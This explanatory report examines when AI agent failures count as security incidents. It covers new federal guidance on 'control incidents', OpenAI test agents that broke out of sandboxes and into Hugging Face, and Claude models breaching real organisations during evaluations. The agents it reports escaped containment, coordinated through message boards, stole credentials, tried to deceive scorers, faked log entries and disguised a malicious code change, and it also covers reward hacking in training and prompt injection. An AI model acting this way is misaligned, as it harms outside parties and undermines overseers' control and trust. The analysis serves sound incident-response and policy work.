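CAISI's most relevant guidance since then gives agents' own misbehaviour a separate name. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The guidance, published on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary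 practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Companies that use such agents can apply them too.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must set the limits of the agent's task or keep people in charge of it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the AI is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's system.

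In a NIST presentation in May, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) listed several roles that AI can play in an incident. He matched one of them, victim or target, to the working definition. The October document changes the emphasis by adding a category for the reverse case.

Replit's deletion seems to meet the new definition, since the agent overrode an explicit limit and, as far as anyone has reported, no outsider told it to. The refund agent mostly does not, because deciding on refunds is its job and a wrong refusal breaks no limit on its task. A payment that the airline had forbidden might count, because the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. So the new definition covers agents that exceed their limits, but not most of the inconsistency that the Princeton researchers measured.

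The recommended controls, however, come largely from cybersecurity. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists least privilege, a short list of permitted network connections and a monitored gateway for those connections. It also advises operators to plant decoys that reveal when an agent has strayed, to decide in advance when to shut the agent down, and to check that the logs, monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting it.

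The definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor an adversary directed, so the agencies exclude behaviour caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor. The TechRadar article calls this a blind spot, because a company needs help when an agent damages its systems, whatever the cause. The definition is also hard to apply in an emergency. When an agent deletes a database, responders have to stop the agent and restore the data before they can tell whether anyone directed the deletion.

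## What if the model itself acts like an intruder?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. The agents searched for weaknesses because that seemed a way to pass their test. Nobody had poisoned or hijacked them, and they were not failing at random. CAISI's category of uncompromised models that threaten security covers this behaviour, but it is hard to say whether Hugging Face suffered an attack or an accident.

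### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI says in its technical report of August 2026 that the agents worked in sandboxes, sealed-off environments meant to have no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. A server inside its network supplied the software packages the agents needed.

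The first signs of trouble came two months earlier, in training. On 8 May, an agent completing a spreadsheet needed online documents it could not reach. It tried to break into the package server to get them, but failed. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity.

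On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call traced the activity to a test and said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI then found the intrusion, rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July. Early the next morning, agents reached the internet again, and by that evening they had a new message board.

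On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from having access to one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

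Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, before the company knew who was responsible. By then, the company had closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. Its investigators used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They tried commercial models first, but the safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The investigators then ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

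OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July, this time about agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July. It stopped the test, locked away the weights of the research models involved and halted all work on the main one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

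### What were the agents after?

OpenAI invited two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, without its usual filters.

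Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They did not submit the flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. (Words such as "concluded" refer to the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked, and imply nothing about awareness.) Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to deceive the scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents obtained the flags, so they could have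 scored full marks with the ones they already had.

OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or records of other attempts. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check the results in detail. On either account, the agents broke into a real company to get a better score.

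The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One stayed out of the attack because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, which it considered social engineering. None alerted a human, and only a handful considered doing so. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

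The agents also tried to hide what they had done, mostly from the automated scorer. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, all of which were small experiments as far as the researchers could tell. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a description that made it look like routine diagnostics.

The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

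### Anthropic's three breaches

The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, about one in 23,500, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. These were the breaches mentioned earlier, in which the models were told they were in an offline simulation but the testing partner's machines were online.

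In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 read instructions, supposedly written for a fictional company's programmers, to install a package that did not exist. It published malware under that name on PyPI, as attackers do with package names that coding assistants invent. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to continue the attack. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

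Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. The false instructions support this judgement. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models did not have to break out of anything, and for most of each run they thought what they found was part of the exercise.

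Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse, because in all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that the internet was not real. Only the research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees some sign that newer models behave better, but accepts that three unplanned incidents can't establish a trend.

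### Attack or accident?

For the victims, these events were hard to distinguish from attacks by people. The intruders searched for weaknesses, used stolen credentials and kept going when something failed. OpenAI's agents also adapted to its defences. After it closed their first way out, they found a second within hours of the restart. Hugging Face responded as it would have to a human intruder, and it would have been wrong to do less. The intrusion is also clearly a security problem under the property-based definition, because outsiders to Hugging Face read private data that they had no right to see.

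The attacker-based definition handles this case poorly. Under it, the Hugging Face intrusion appeared on 16 July to be a security breach and turned out on 21 July not to be one, although nothing about the intrusion had changed. Hugging Face's chief executive said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent matters for deciding how much to blame OpenAI, but the credentials were stolen either way.

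A defender of the attacker-based view could count any system that searches for weaknesses and adapts to defences as an attacker, whether or not a person directs it. This definition keeps the reason security is a separate discipline, which is that opponents seek out the worst case. It would cover the agents in both companies' tests but not the airline agent that approves refunds inconsistently. However, it makes the boundary less clear, because ordinary software also searches for weaknesses. When an engineer points a vulnerability scanner at the wrong network by mistake, most people would call it the engineer's accident, even though the scanner tries one weakness after another.

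The case for calling these events accidents rests on what people intended. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted the models to enter those systems. Both companies had made ordinary mistakes: OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and shared credentials, and Anthropic's partner left machines connected to the internet. An engineer investigating a train crash would look for a similar chain of errors. Avižienis and colleagues would class these mistakes as non-malicious faults. But their definition of a malicious fault includes one that somebody introduces to reach confidential information, and the agents did set out to reach some. Avižienis and colleagues were writing in 2004 and did not have to decide whether an agent counts as "somebody".

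### Why average failure rates mislead

An average failure rate is a useful guide when a system hits weak points only by chance. An agent that is stuck on its task tries one action after another until something works, so it hits weak points far more often, and the failure rate measured in ordinary use no longer applies.

A test's result also depends on which tasks it includes. Suppose agents misbehave 47 times as often on unsolved tasks as on others, which was the ratio for the tasks discussed on OpenAI's message board. A tester who removed the unsolved 22% of tasks to clean up the benchmark would then measure an average rate of misbehaviour 91% lower, but the models would behave just as badly the next time a customer asked for something impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work, so short tests would make models look safer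 than they are.

Communication between agents makes an average still less informative. Suppose 1,200 agents search independently, and each has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of finding a way out. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, the chance that at least one gets out is about 70%. Without communication, the expected number that get out is 1.2. If the first to succeed tells the others and 90% follow, the expected number rises to 0.7 × 0.9 × 1,200, or about 750. The 90% is realistic, since Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the agents already established on the board joined the attack. However, copies of one model tend to try the same things, so their searches would not be fully independent, which would lower the 70% somewhat.

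Capping what an agent can lose or spend still helps, but only while the cap stays in force. An agent that controls the server enforcing its restrictions can change them. OpenAI therefore recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that an agent that defeats one is still restricted by the others.

Assuming the worst about every agent would overstate the danger. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and only about 1,200 used the main board. Those agents had a limited aim, and one that could have deleted Hugging Face's machines did not, whereas a human intruder bent on damage might have.

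### Is the model an insider threat?

An insider threat is someone who misuses access an organisation has given them, such as a bank clerk who looks up a celebrity's account. OpenAI's agents fit this description in one respect, because they built their first message board with credentials the company had issued to them, without exploiting any flaw. Defences at the outer boundary do little against someone already inside, so organisations limit what each employee can reach, watch for unusual behaviour and make sure they can withdraw access quickly. All of these would have helped OpenAI. The comparison doesn't help Hugging Face, because the agents were outsiders there.

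An AI agent also differs from a human insider in its motives. An employer worried about insiders looks for debts, grievances or contact with a rival. An agent has none of these, and its tendency to cheat comes from its training and its task. A background check on a model would therefore have to examine how its developer trained it.

Punishment and deterrence do not carry over either. A clerk who thinks of selling customers' data must weigh the money against losing a job or going to prison, but threatening an agent with shutdown is unlikely to have the same effect. Some agents on the board agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, because the results might help the others. One asked only for volunteers who would accept "permadeath". Deterrence may still work on the company that runs the agents, whose managers have money and reputations to lose.

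Copies of a model also undermine a standard protection against insiders. Banks often require two employees to approve a large payment, because both are unlikely to be dishonest at once. Two copies of the same model may both tend to misbehave in the same way, so the second approval could add little. Using a different model as the second approver should help, but different models can also work together, as GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model did on OpenAI's message board.

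In other ways, a developer has more power over a model than an employer has over its staff. The developer can read much of the model's written reasoning, test the model thousands of times, and retrain or delete it. None of this would be lawful or possible with an employee, which suggests treating the model as a defective product.

### Or is it a fault in training?

On this reading, talk of intruders distracts from a problem in how the models are trained. OpenAI's models broke out because training had rewarded them for it. The company reviewed its records and found an agent whose task was to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the test, copied the original and received full reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, using a tool that could not set one. It gave itself control of the machine, changed the time and was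 also rewarded.

Such behaviour grew more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become much more frequent overall, but serious ones, such as those passing on data an agent was not meant to share, rose sharply. A reader of Cotra's essay on the incident for the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested that this happens because communication and concealment help a system that is trying very hard to complete a task. Cotra, who helped to lead the investigation, calls the incident a major warning shot.

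The remedies, then, are to repair broken tasks, stop rewarding cheating and tell models plainly what is out of bounds. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if their instructions had said which systems were in scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's remedy removes the cause. After its incident, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to attack other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

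That is a large improvement, and the best evidence for treating the problem as one of specification. But if each agent's chance of escaping fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, a round of 1,200 agents would still have a 1.2% chance of at least one escape, and 100 such rounds would bring the chance back to 70%. OpenAI doubts that it can find every broken task in training runs of this size. It also says that users sometimes want the model to find a shortcut, which makes the line between ingenuity and cheating hard to teach.

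Treating this behaviour as a security problem means assuming that some of the tendency will remain. The model is therefore kept in an environment that would hold a skilled human attacker, with independent barriers, constant monitoring and a quick way to stop everything. This approach is mostly compatible with fixing the training, but the two differ on impossible tasks. An engineer fixing the training would remove them, while a security tester would keep some, in a well-sealed environment, to see whether the model still tries to break out.

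They also differ over when an incident is finished. Two of OpenAI's responses show the risk of following either one alone. On 27 June, the staff on call saw that the suspicious activity came from the company's own test and let it continue. On 5 July, responders treated the same kind of activity as a break-in, repaired the server and let the tests restart with models that still tended to look for a way out. The attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

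OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is writing a procedure for its security, safety and alignment staff to respond together. OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, whichever kind of incident it turns out to be.

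## How do standards, laws and bug-reporting programmes draw the line?

At a hypothetical company, an AI customer-service agent can edit and delete records in the customer database. The company's written security policy and the agent's instructions both forbid it to delete live accounts. In one case, the mistaken deletion, an employee asks the agent to clear out some test accounts, and it also deletes the records of 5,000 real customers, though nobody tricked it. In another, the hijacked deletion, the agent reads an email containing a hidden instruction to delete the same 5,000 records, and obeys. In both cases, the software allowed the agent to delete the records, and as far as anyone knows no outsider saw the data.

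Nearly every rule on the subject treats the hijacked deletion as a security matter. Whether the mistaken deletion also counts depends mostly on the rule's purpose.

### Information-security standards

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) covers both deletions. It sorts threat sources into four types: hostile attacks, human errors, structural failures in things the organisation controls (including its software), and disasters, accidents or failures outside its control. A server might go offline because of a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an administrator's slip, a hardware fault or a power cut, and NIST counts all five as possible sources of the same threat event. Under this scheme, the hijacked deletion is a hostile attack, and the mistaken deletion fits best as a structural failure of software.

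Other NIST publications also include accidents in their definitions of a *threat source*. NIST's online glossary collects these definitions, most of which cover both deliberate exploitation of a vulnerability and "a situation and method that may accidentally trigger" one. Another explicitly includes natural disasters, technical failures and human error.

However, NIST counts something as a threat only if it could do harm through unauthorised access to information, its unauthorised destruction, disclosure or modification, or denial of service. The loss of 5,000 records that the agent was told to keep fits this definition. A museum chatbot that gives the wrong closing time does none of these things, and neither does an airline agent that grants refunds inconsistently, unless a wrongly approved refund counts as an unauthorised modification of information.

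The resulting duty is to assess the risk, and the method depends on the cause. NIST puts accidents and attacks under one heading, but it bases the likelihood of an attack on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets, and the likelihood of other events on past experience and data. If the agent wrongly deleted records twice in its first 20,000 jobs, the company can expect about five such errors in the next 50,000. It cannot forecast hijackings this way, partly because an attacker who meets a safeguard may wait, pick a less protected target, add resources or change method, which NIST calls threat shifting.

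NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalogue of safeguards. Federal agencies must use it for systems outside national security, and anyone else may. It follows a federal statute in defining an incident as an event that either jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority", or violates the law or an organisation's security policies.

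The hijacked deletion meets both parts of that definition. The mistaken deletion qualifies under the part about policies because the agent broke a written one, though someone might argue that the agent had authority because the software let it delete records. The case would be less clear at a company without such a policy, but NIST's commentary supports a broad reading. It lists "malfunctions due to design or implementation errors and omissions" as a class of incident, alongside malicious attacks.

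Most of the duties are the same for both deletions. The organisation must make and protect backups, restore the system after "a disruption, compromise, or failure", record each incident and require staff to report suspected ones. NIST lets the organisation decide details such as how often to back up and how quickly to restore. The hijacked deletion may require extra work if the system needs more protection, because a further control then calls for analysis of malicious code and other traces left after an incident, which here would include the email.

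NIST's glossary also implies that an agent cannot be an insider threat, because an "insider" has to be a person. An agent can be a "user", since that term includes processes acting on a person's behalf. An employee who carelessly gives an agent access to the wrong accounts could be an insider threat, because NIST includes harm that insiders do "unwittingly".

### Does SP 800-53 deal only with attackers?

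In their reply to CAISI's request for advice on agents, five Princeton University researchers claimed that NIST's SP 800-53 and AI Risk Management Framework "address adversarial security" but do not fully cover the security risks of unreliable agents.

The first half of that claim understates what SP 800-53 covers. Its summary lists human errors, natural disasters and structural failures alongside hostile attacks, and NIST's previous edition covered human errors "both intentional and unintentional". SP 800-53 defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, so a weakness can qualify even if nobody would ever exploit it. One optional control makes a system shut down automatically when it detects a security violation. NIST's examples of violations include "serious errors in software programs" that could disrupt an organisation's work or endanger people.

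The second half of the claim is right, because SP 800-53's backup and incident controls help an organisation prepare for a malfunction and recover from it but do not measure how consistently an agent behaves. An agency could follow them fully without ever running its agent five times on the same task or rewording the instructions. It could then restore records the agent had deleted without knowing how often to expect further deletions.

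The Princeton researchers suggest that agents should have to reach minimum reliability scores before release and be retested regularly, because suppliers often update their models. They also want a reporting system like American aviation's, with each incident labelled by the kind of unreliability involved. SP 800-53 already requires organisations to record incidents, so the reporting system would mostly add detail to those records.

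### Rules written for AI

The Princeton description fits even less well with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023. The framework lists "valid and reliable" as a characteristic of trustworthy AI separate from "secure and resilient". In the framework, a secure system preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that "prevent unauthorized access and use", and a resilient one can withstand unexpected adverse events and recover from them.

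Under this framework, the hijacked deletion is a failure of security, and the mistaken deletion is mainly a failure of reliability. In both cases, the company would lack resilience if it could not recover the records. The framework advises organisations to track and respond to "incidents and errors", so the label makes little difference to what they should do next.

NIST also publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, last revised in 2025, that covers attacks and mitigations. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. The hijacked deletion counts as a prompt injection, but the mistaken deletion falls outside the taxonomy because it has no attacker. The taxonomy gives specialists a common vocabulary and imposes no duties.

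Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals separately with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It covers only high-risk systems, and its duties do not apply yet. It would not normally cover an agent that maintains a shop's customer list, but it could cover one that is part of a lender's system for judging creditworthiness.

Paragraph 4 requires such a system to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies that may occur within the system". It lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible measures. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities, including through data poisoning and deceptive inputs. The mistaken deletion therefore raises a robustness question, and the hijacked deletion a cybersecurity one.

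Paragraph 1 also requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" in all three respects throughout their life. If a lender's agent approved the same application three times out of five, its developer would struggle to show that it met this standard. Inconsistency can therefore be unlawful under the Act without being classed as a security problem.

*For Policy's Sake*, a post by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company, argues that regulators should keep safety and security separate. In the post, safety means protecting people from AI, and security means protecting AI from malicious people. The lawyer fears that officials who confuse the two will impose the wrong requirements. For example, they might treat tests with hostile inputs purely as a security exercise, when the purpose is to keep people from getting hurt.

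The Act partly supports this argument, because it sets separate duties for errors and attacks. But the post describes Article 15 as containing the core security obligations, which is accurate for paragraph 5 and misleading for the rest. A company that relied on that description might give the whole article to its security team and leave nobody responsible for accuracy. The lawyer accepts that the distinction is not clean in engineering practice but defends it as a way of assigning responsibility.

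### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers both deletions if the records contain personal data. Article 4 defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security leading to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it.

A breach of security under the GDPR need not involve an intruder, because Article 32, which sets out the duty to keep data secure, requires organisations to consider accidental as well as unlawful destruction. European regulators' guidance on breaches likewise gives accidental deletion as an example of lost availability.

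What the company must do next depends on the danger to its customers. It has to document both deletions. It must notify the regulator, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it generally has to tell the customers too. (In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification of the regulator only when the risk is high.)

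If the company restores all 5,000 records from a backup within minutes, it may only have to document what happened. If the records listed patients' allergies and no backup existed, it would probably have to notify everyone. It can report the loss before finding out whether somebody hijacked the agent, because it can supply the details in stages. The cause can still affect the risk. An attacker who could make the agent delete records might also have made it send copies somewhere. The company would have less reason to fear this if the deletion was a mistake.

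The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach does not cover unreliability in general. If the airline agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the customer may have a complaint, but the airline has not lost, altered or disclosed their data.

### Vulnerability lists

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software vulnerability a standard number, so that suppliers and customers can tell when they are discussing the same one. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that "can be exploited, causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow violations of a security policy.

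CVE numbers identify flaws rather than incidents, so neither deletion would get one. The flaw behind the hijacked deletion could get one, because outsiders can exploit an agent's tendency to obey instructions in emails. In 2025, Microsoft's Copilot assistant received a CVE number for a similar flaw, which let an attacker's email make it leak data.

An agent that sometimes deletes the wrong accounts is a harder case. If an outsider could predict or provoke the error, it would be exploitable and might be given a number. If not, the wording about violating a policy gives some support for including it, but a tendency to make occasional errors is not a distinct flaw that a supplier can fix and mark as closed.

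The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a list of ten leading risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs). The 2025 edition covers both deletions. Its first entry is prompt injection. Another entry, "excessive agency", covers the damage done by agents with more functions, permissions or independence than they need, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The company's agent had permission to delete live accounts, which the company never wanted it to do. Removing that permission would have prevented both deletions.

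OWASP also lists misinformation, meaning false output that looks credible. Its examples include the invented package name that an attacker registers and a medical chatbot that gives harmful advice with no attacker involved. This entry is the clearest case among these rules of a security organisation treating a wrong answer as a security risk. But OWASP's list only advises developers on what to check, so a broad entry places no burden on anyone.

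### Bug bounties

A bug-bounty programme pays outsiders who find and report weaknesses. Companies have a strong reason to keep the scope narrow, because they must investigate every report and pay for the valid ones.

Google opened a reward programme for its AI products in October 2025. The programme accepts reports of what Google calls rogue actions, in which an attack changes somebody else's account or data with a clear effect on security. An email that made a Google assistant delete a user's records would qualify. Google excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own content rules, and other complaints about what a model says. It asks users to report those through the product's feedback tools, which record details its safety staff need, such as the model version. Fixing these problems often requires further training rather than a single repair.

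Microsoft grades prompt injection by what it lets an attacker do to other people. An injection that takes privileged actions on another user's behalf can count as a serious vulnerability, but one that affects only the person who typed it does not qualify for a reward. Microsoft also does not treat output that is merely wrong as a vulnerability.

OpenAI's original programme, which began in 2023, excludes problems with the content of a model's answers unless they have a further, verifiable effect on security. In 2026, the company added a separate safety programme, which accepts reports of planted text that hijacks a user's agent if the attack works reliably. The hijacked deletion might therefore reach OpenAI as a safety report, although it is a security failure under both the attacker-based and property-based definitions.

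Requiring attacks to be reliable makes reports easier to check but can exclude real dangers. A programme may consider an injection that works one time in ten too erratic to accept. But someone who sends it to 30 separate agents has about a 96% chance of hijacking at least one, if the attempts are independent.

### The two deletions compared

The table is based on the assumptions that the records contain personal data, that the agent is part of a high-risk system (for Article 15), and that the company concerned supplies the agent (for the bounty programmes).

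| Rule | Is the mistaken deletion a security matter? | Is the hijacked deletion a security matter? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-30 | Yes, as a structural failure | Yes, as a hostile attack | Assess the risk, using past data for mistakes and the adversary's intent and ability for attacks |
| SP 800-53 | Yes, as a malfunction and a breach of policy | Yes | Restore the data, then record and report the incident |
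| AI Risk Management Framework | Mainly a reliability matter | Yes | Track and respond to both (voluntary) |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | No | Yes | No duty |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No, a robustness matter | Yes, under cybersecurity | Design the system to withstand both |
| GDPR | Yes | Yes | Document both, and notify the regulator and customers according to the risk |
| CVE programme | Only if the flaw meets its definition, usually because someone could exploit it | Yes, for the flaw behind it | Number and publish the flaw |
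| OWASP's 2025 list | Yes, as excessive agency | Yes, as prompt injection and excessive agency | No duty, but advice to cut permissions |
| Google's bounty | No, use product feedback | Yes | Reward for a valid report |
| Microsoft's bounty | No | Yes, if it harms another user | Reward for a valid report |
| OpenAI's bounties | Not in the security programme | Yes, though possibly as a safety report | Reward for a valid report |

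The rules that treat both deletions as security matters mostly protect whoever depends on the data. A customer whose records have vanished needs them back whatever made the agent delete them, so it makes sense for the GDPR and SP 800-53 to require much the same response in both cases. The CVE programme and the bounties aim to get particular product flaws fixed, so their test is whether an outsider could exploit the flaw. The AI Act and NIST's AI framework cover both deletions but use different names for them.

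None of these rules treats the mistaken deletion as a security matter while leaving out the hijacked one. The October guidance comes closest, because it covers the mistaken deletion and excludes the hijacked one. But it gives the mistaken deletion a new name, "control incident", and leaves hijackings to existing cybersecurity procedures.

### Why a definition written for one purpose does not settle the question

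The people who write a law or a programme's rules adjust the breadth of each definition to the duties attached to it. The GDPR can define a breach broadly because the duties rise with the risk, and a harmless breach requires little more than a written record. A bounty programme lacks that flexibility. Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong. A company that paid $100 for each wrong answer would owe $100,000 a day, and people could earn money by asking questions until the chatbot made a mistake. It is sensible for a bounty programme to send such errors to another channel, as Google does, but that isn't evidence that the errors are harmless or that security staff should ignore them.

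Taking a legal definition out of its setting also gives odd results. Under the GDPR, a fire in a clinic's record room can be a personal data breach, because the law covers organised paper files, but the theft of an aircraft's secret designs is not a breach if the files contain no personal data. The legislators were deciding when people should learn that something had happened to their data, so nobody concludes that the fire was an attack or that industrial espionage is not a security matter.

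The GDPR is a good basis for telling 5,000 customers that their records are lost, even if the agent deleted them by mistake. But it doesn't help much in deciding whether the company's security team or its engineers should make the agent more accurate, because it was not written to answer that question.

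## Can an unpredictable model be a national-security risk in law?

In 2026, two American courts had to decide whether a supplier must be malicious to be labelled a security risk. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that could expose government systems to sabotage. The Department relied on two statutes with similar definitions. In August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one statute, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other.

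### How the dispute began

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. The Department did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

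That autumn, the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

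On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. On 3 March, he made formal determinations under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment describes the 2018 act as rarely used. Lin wrote in the March *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that the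 government had never before applied the supply-chain label to an American company.

### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
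| What they might do it to | A national-security system, such as one used for intelligence, military command or weapons | Information technology and related products that an agency buys |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
| Who can use the power | The Department of War | Executive agencies generally |
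| Who hears a challenge | A district court | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

"Adversary" and "subvert" both suggest hostility. Section 4713 leaves more room for a risk without malice, because "any person" includes a friendly supplier, and someone can manipulate a product openly and for good reasons.

The wording doesn't settle whether "otherwise manipulate" covers only hostile acts. Lawyers usually interpret a general term at the end of a list by looking at the specific terms before it. Sabotage and adding malicious functions are hostile acts, so "otherwise manipulate" may mean only other hostile acts. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and the word would be unnecessary if every item already required malice.

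The definitions in § 3252 and § 4713 both require a risk that somebody will do something. NIST's guide to risk assessment also counts power cuts and software faults as threats, but neither statute does. Section 3252 closely resembles the attacker-based definition of security. If § 4713 does not require malice, it falls between the attacker-based and property-based definitions, because it still requires an act by a person.

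### Manipulation, opacity and distrust

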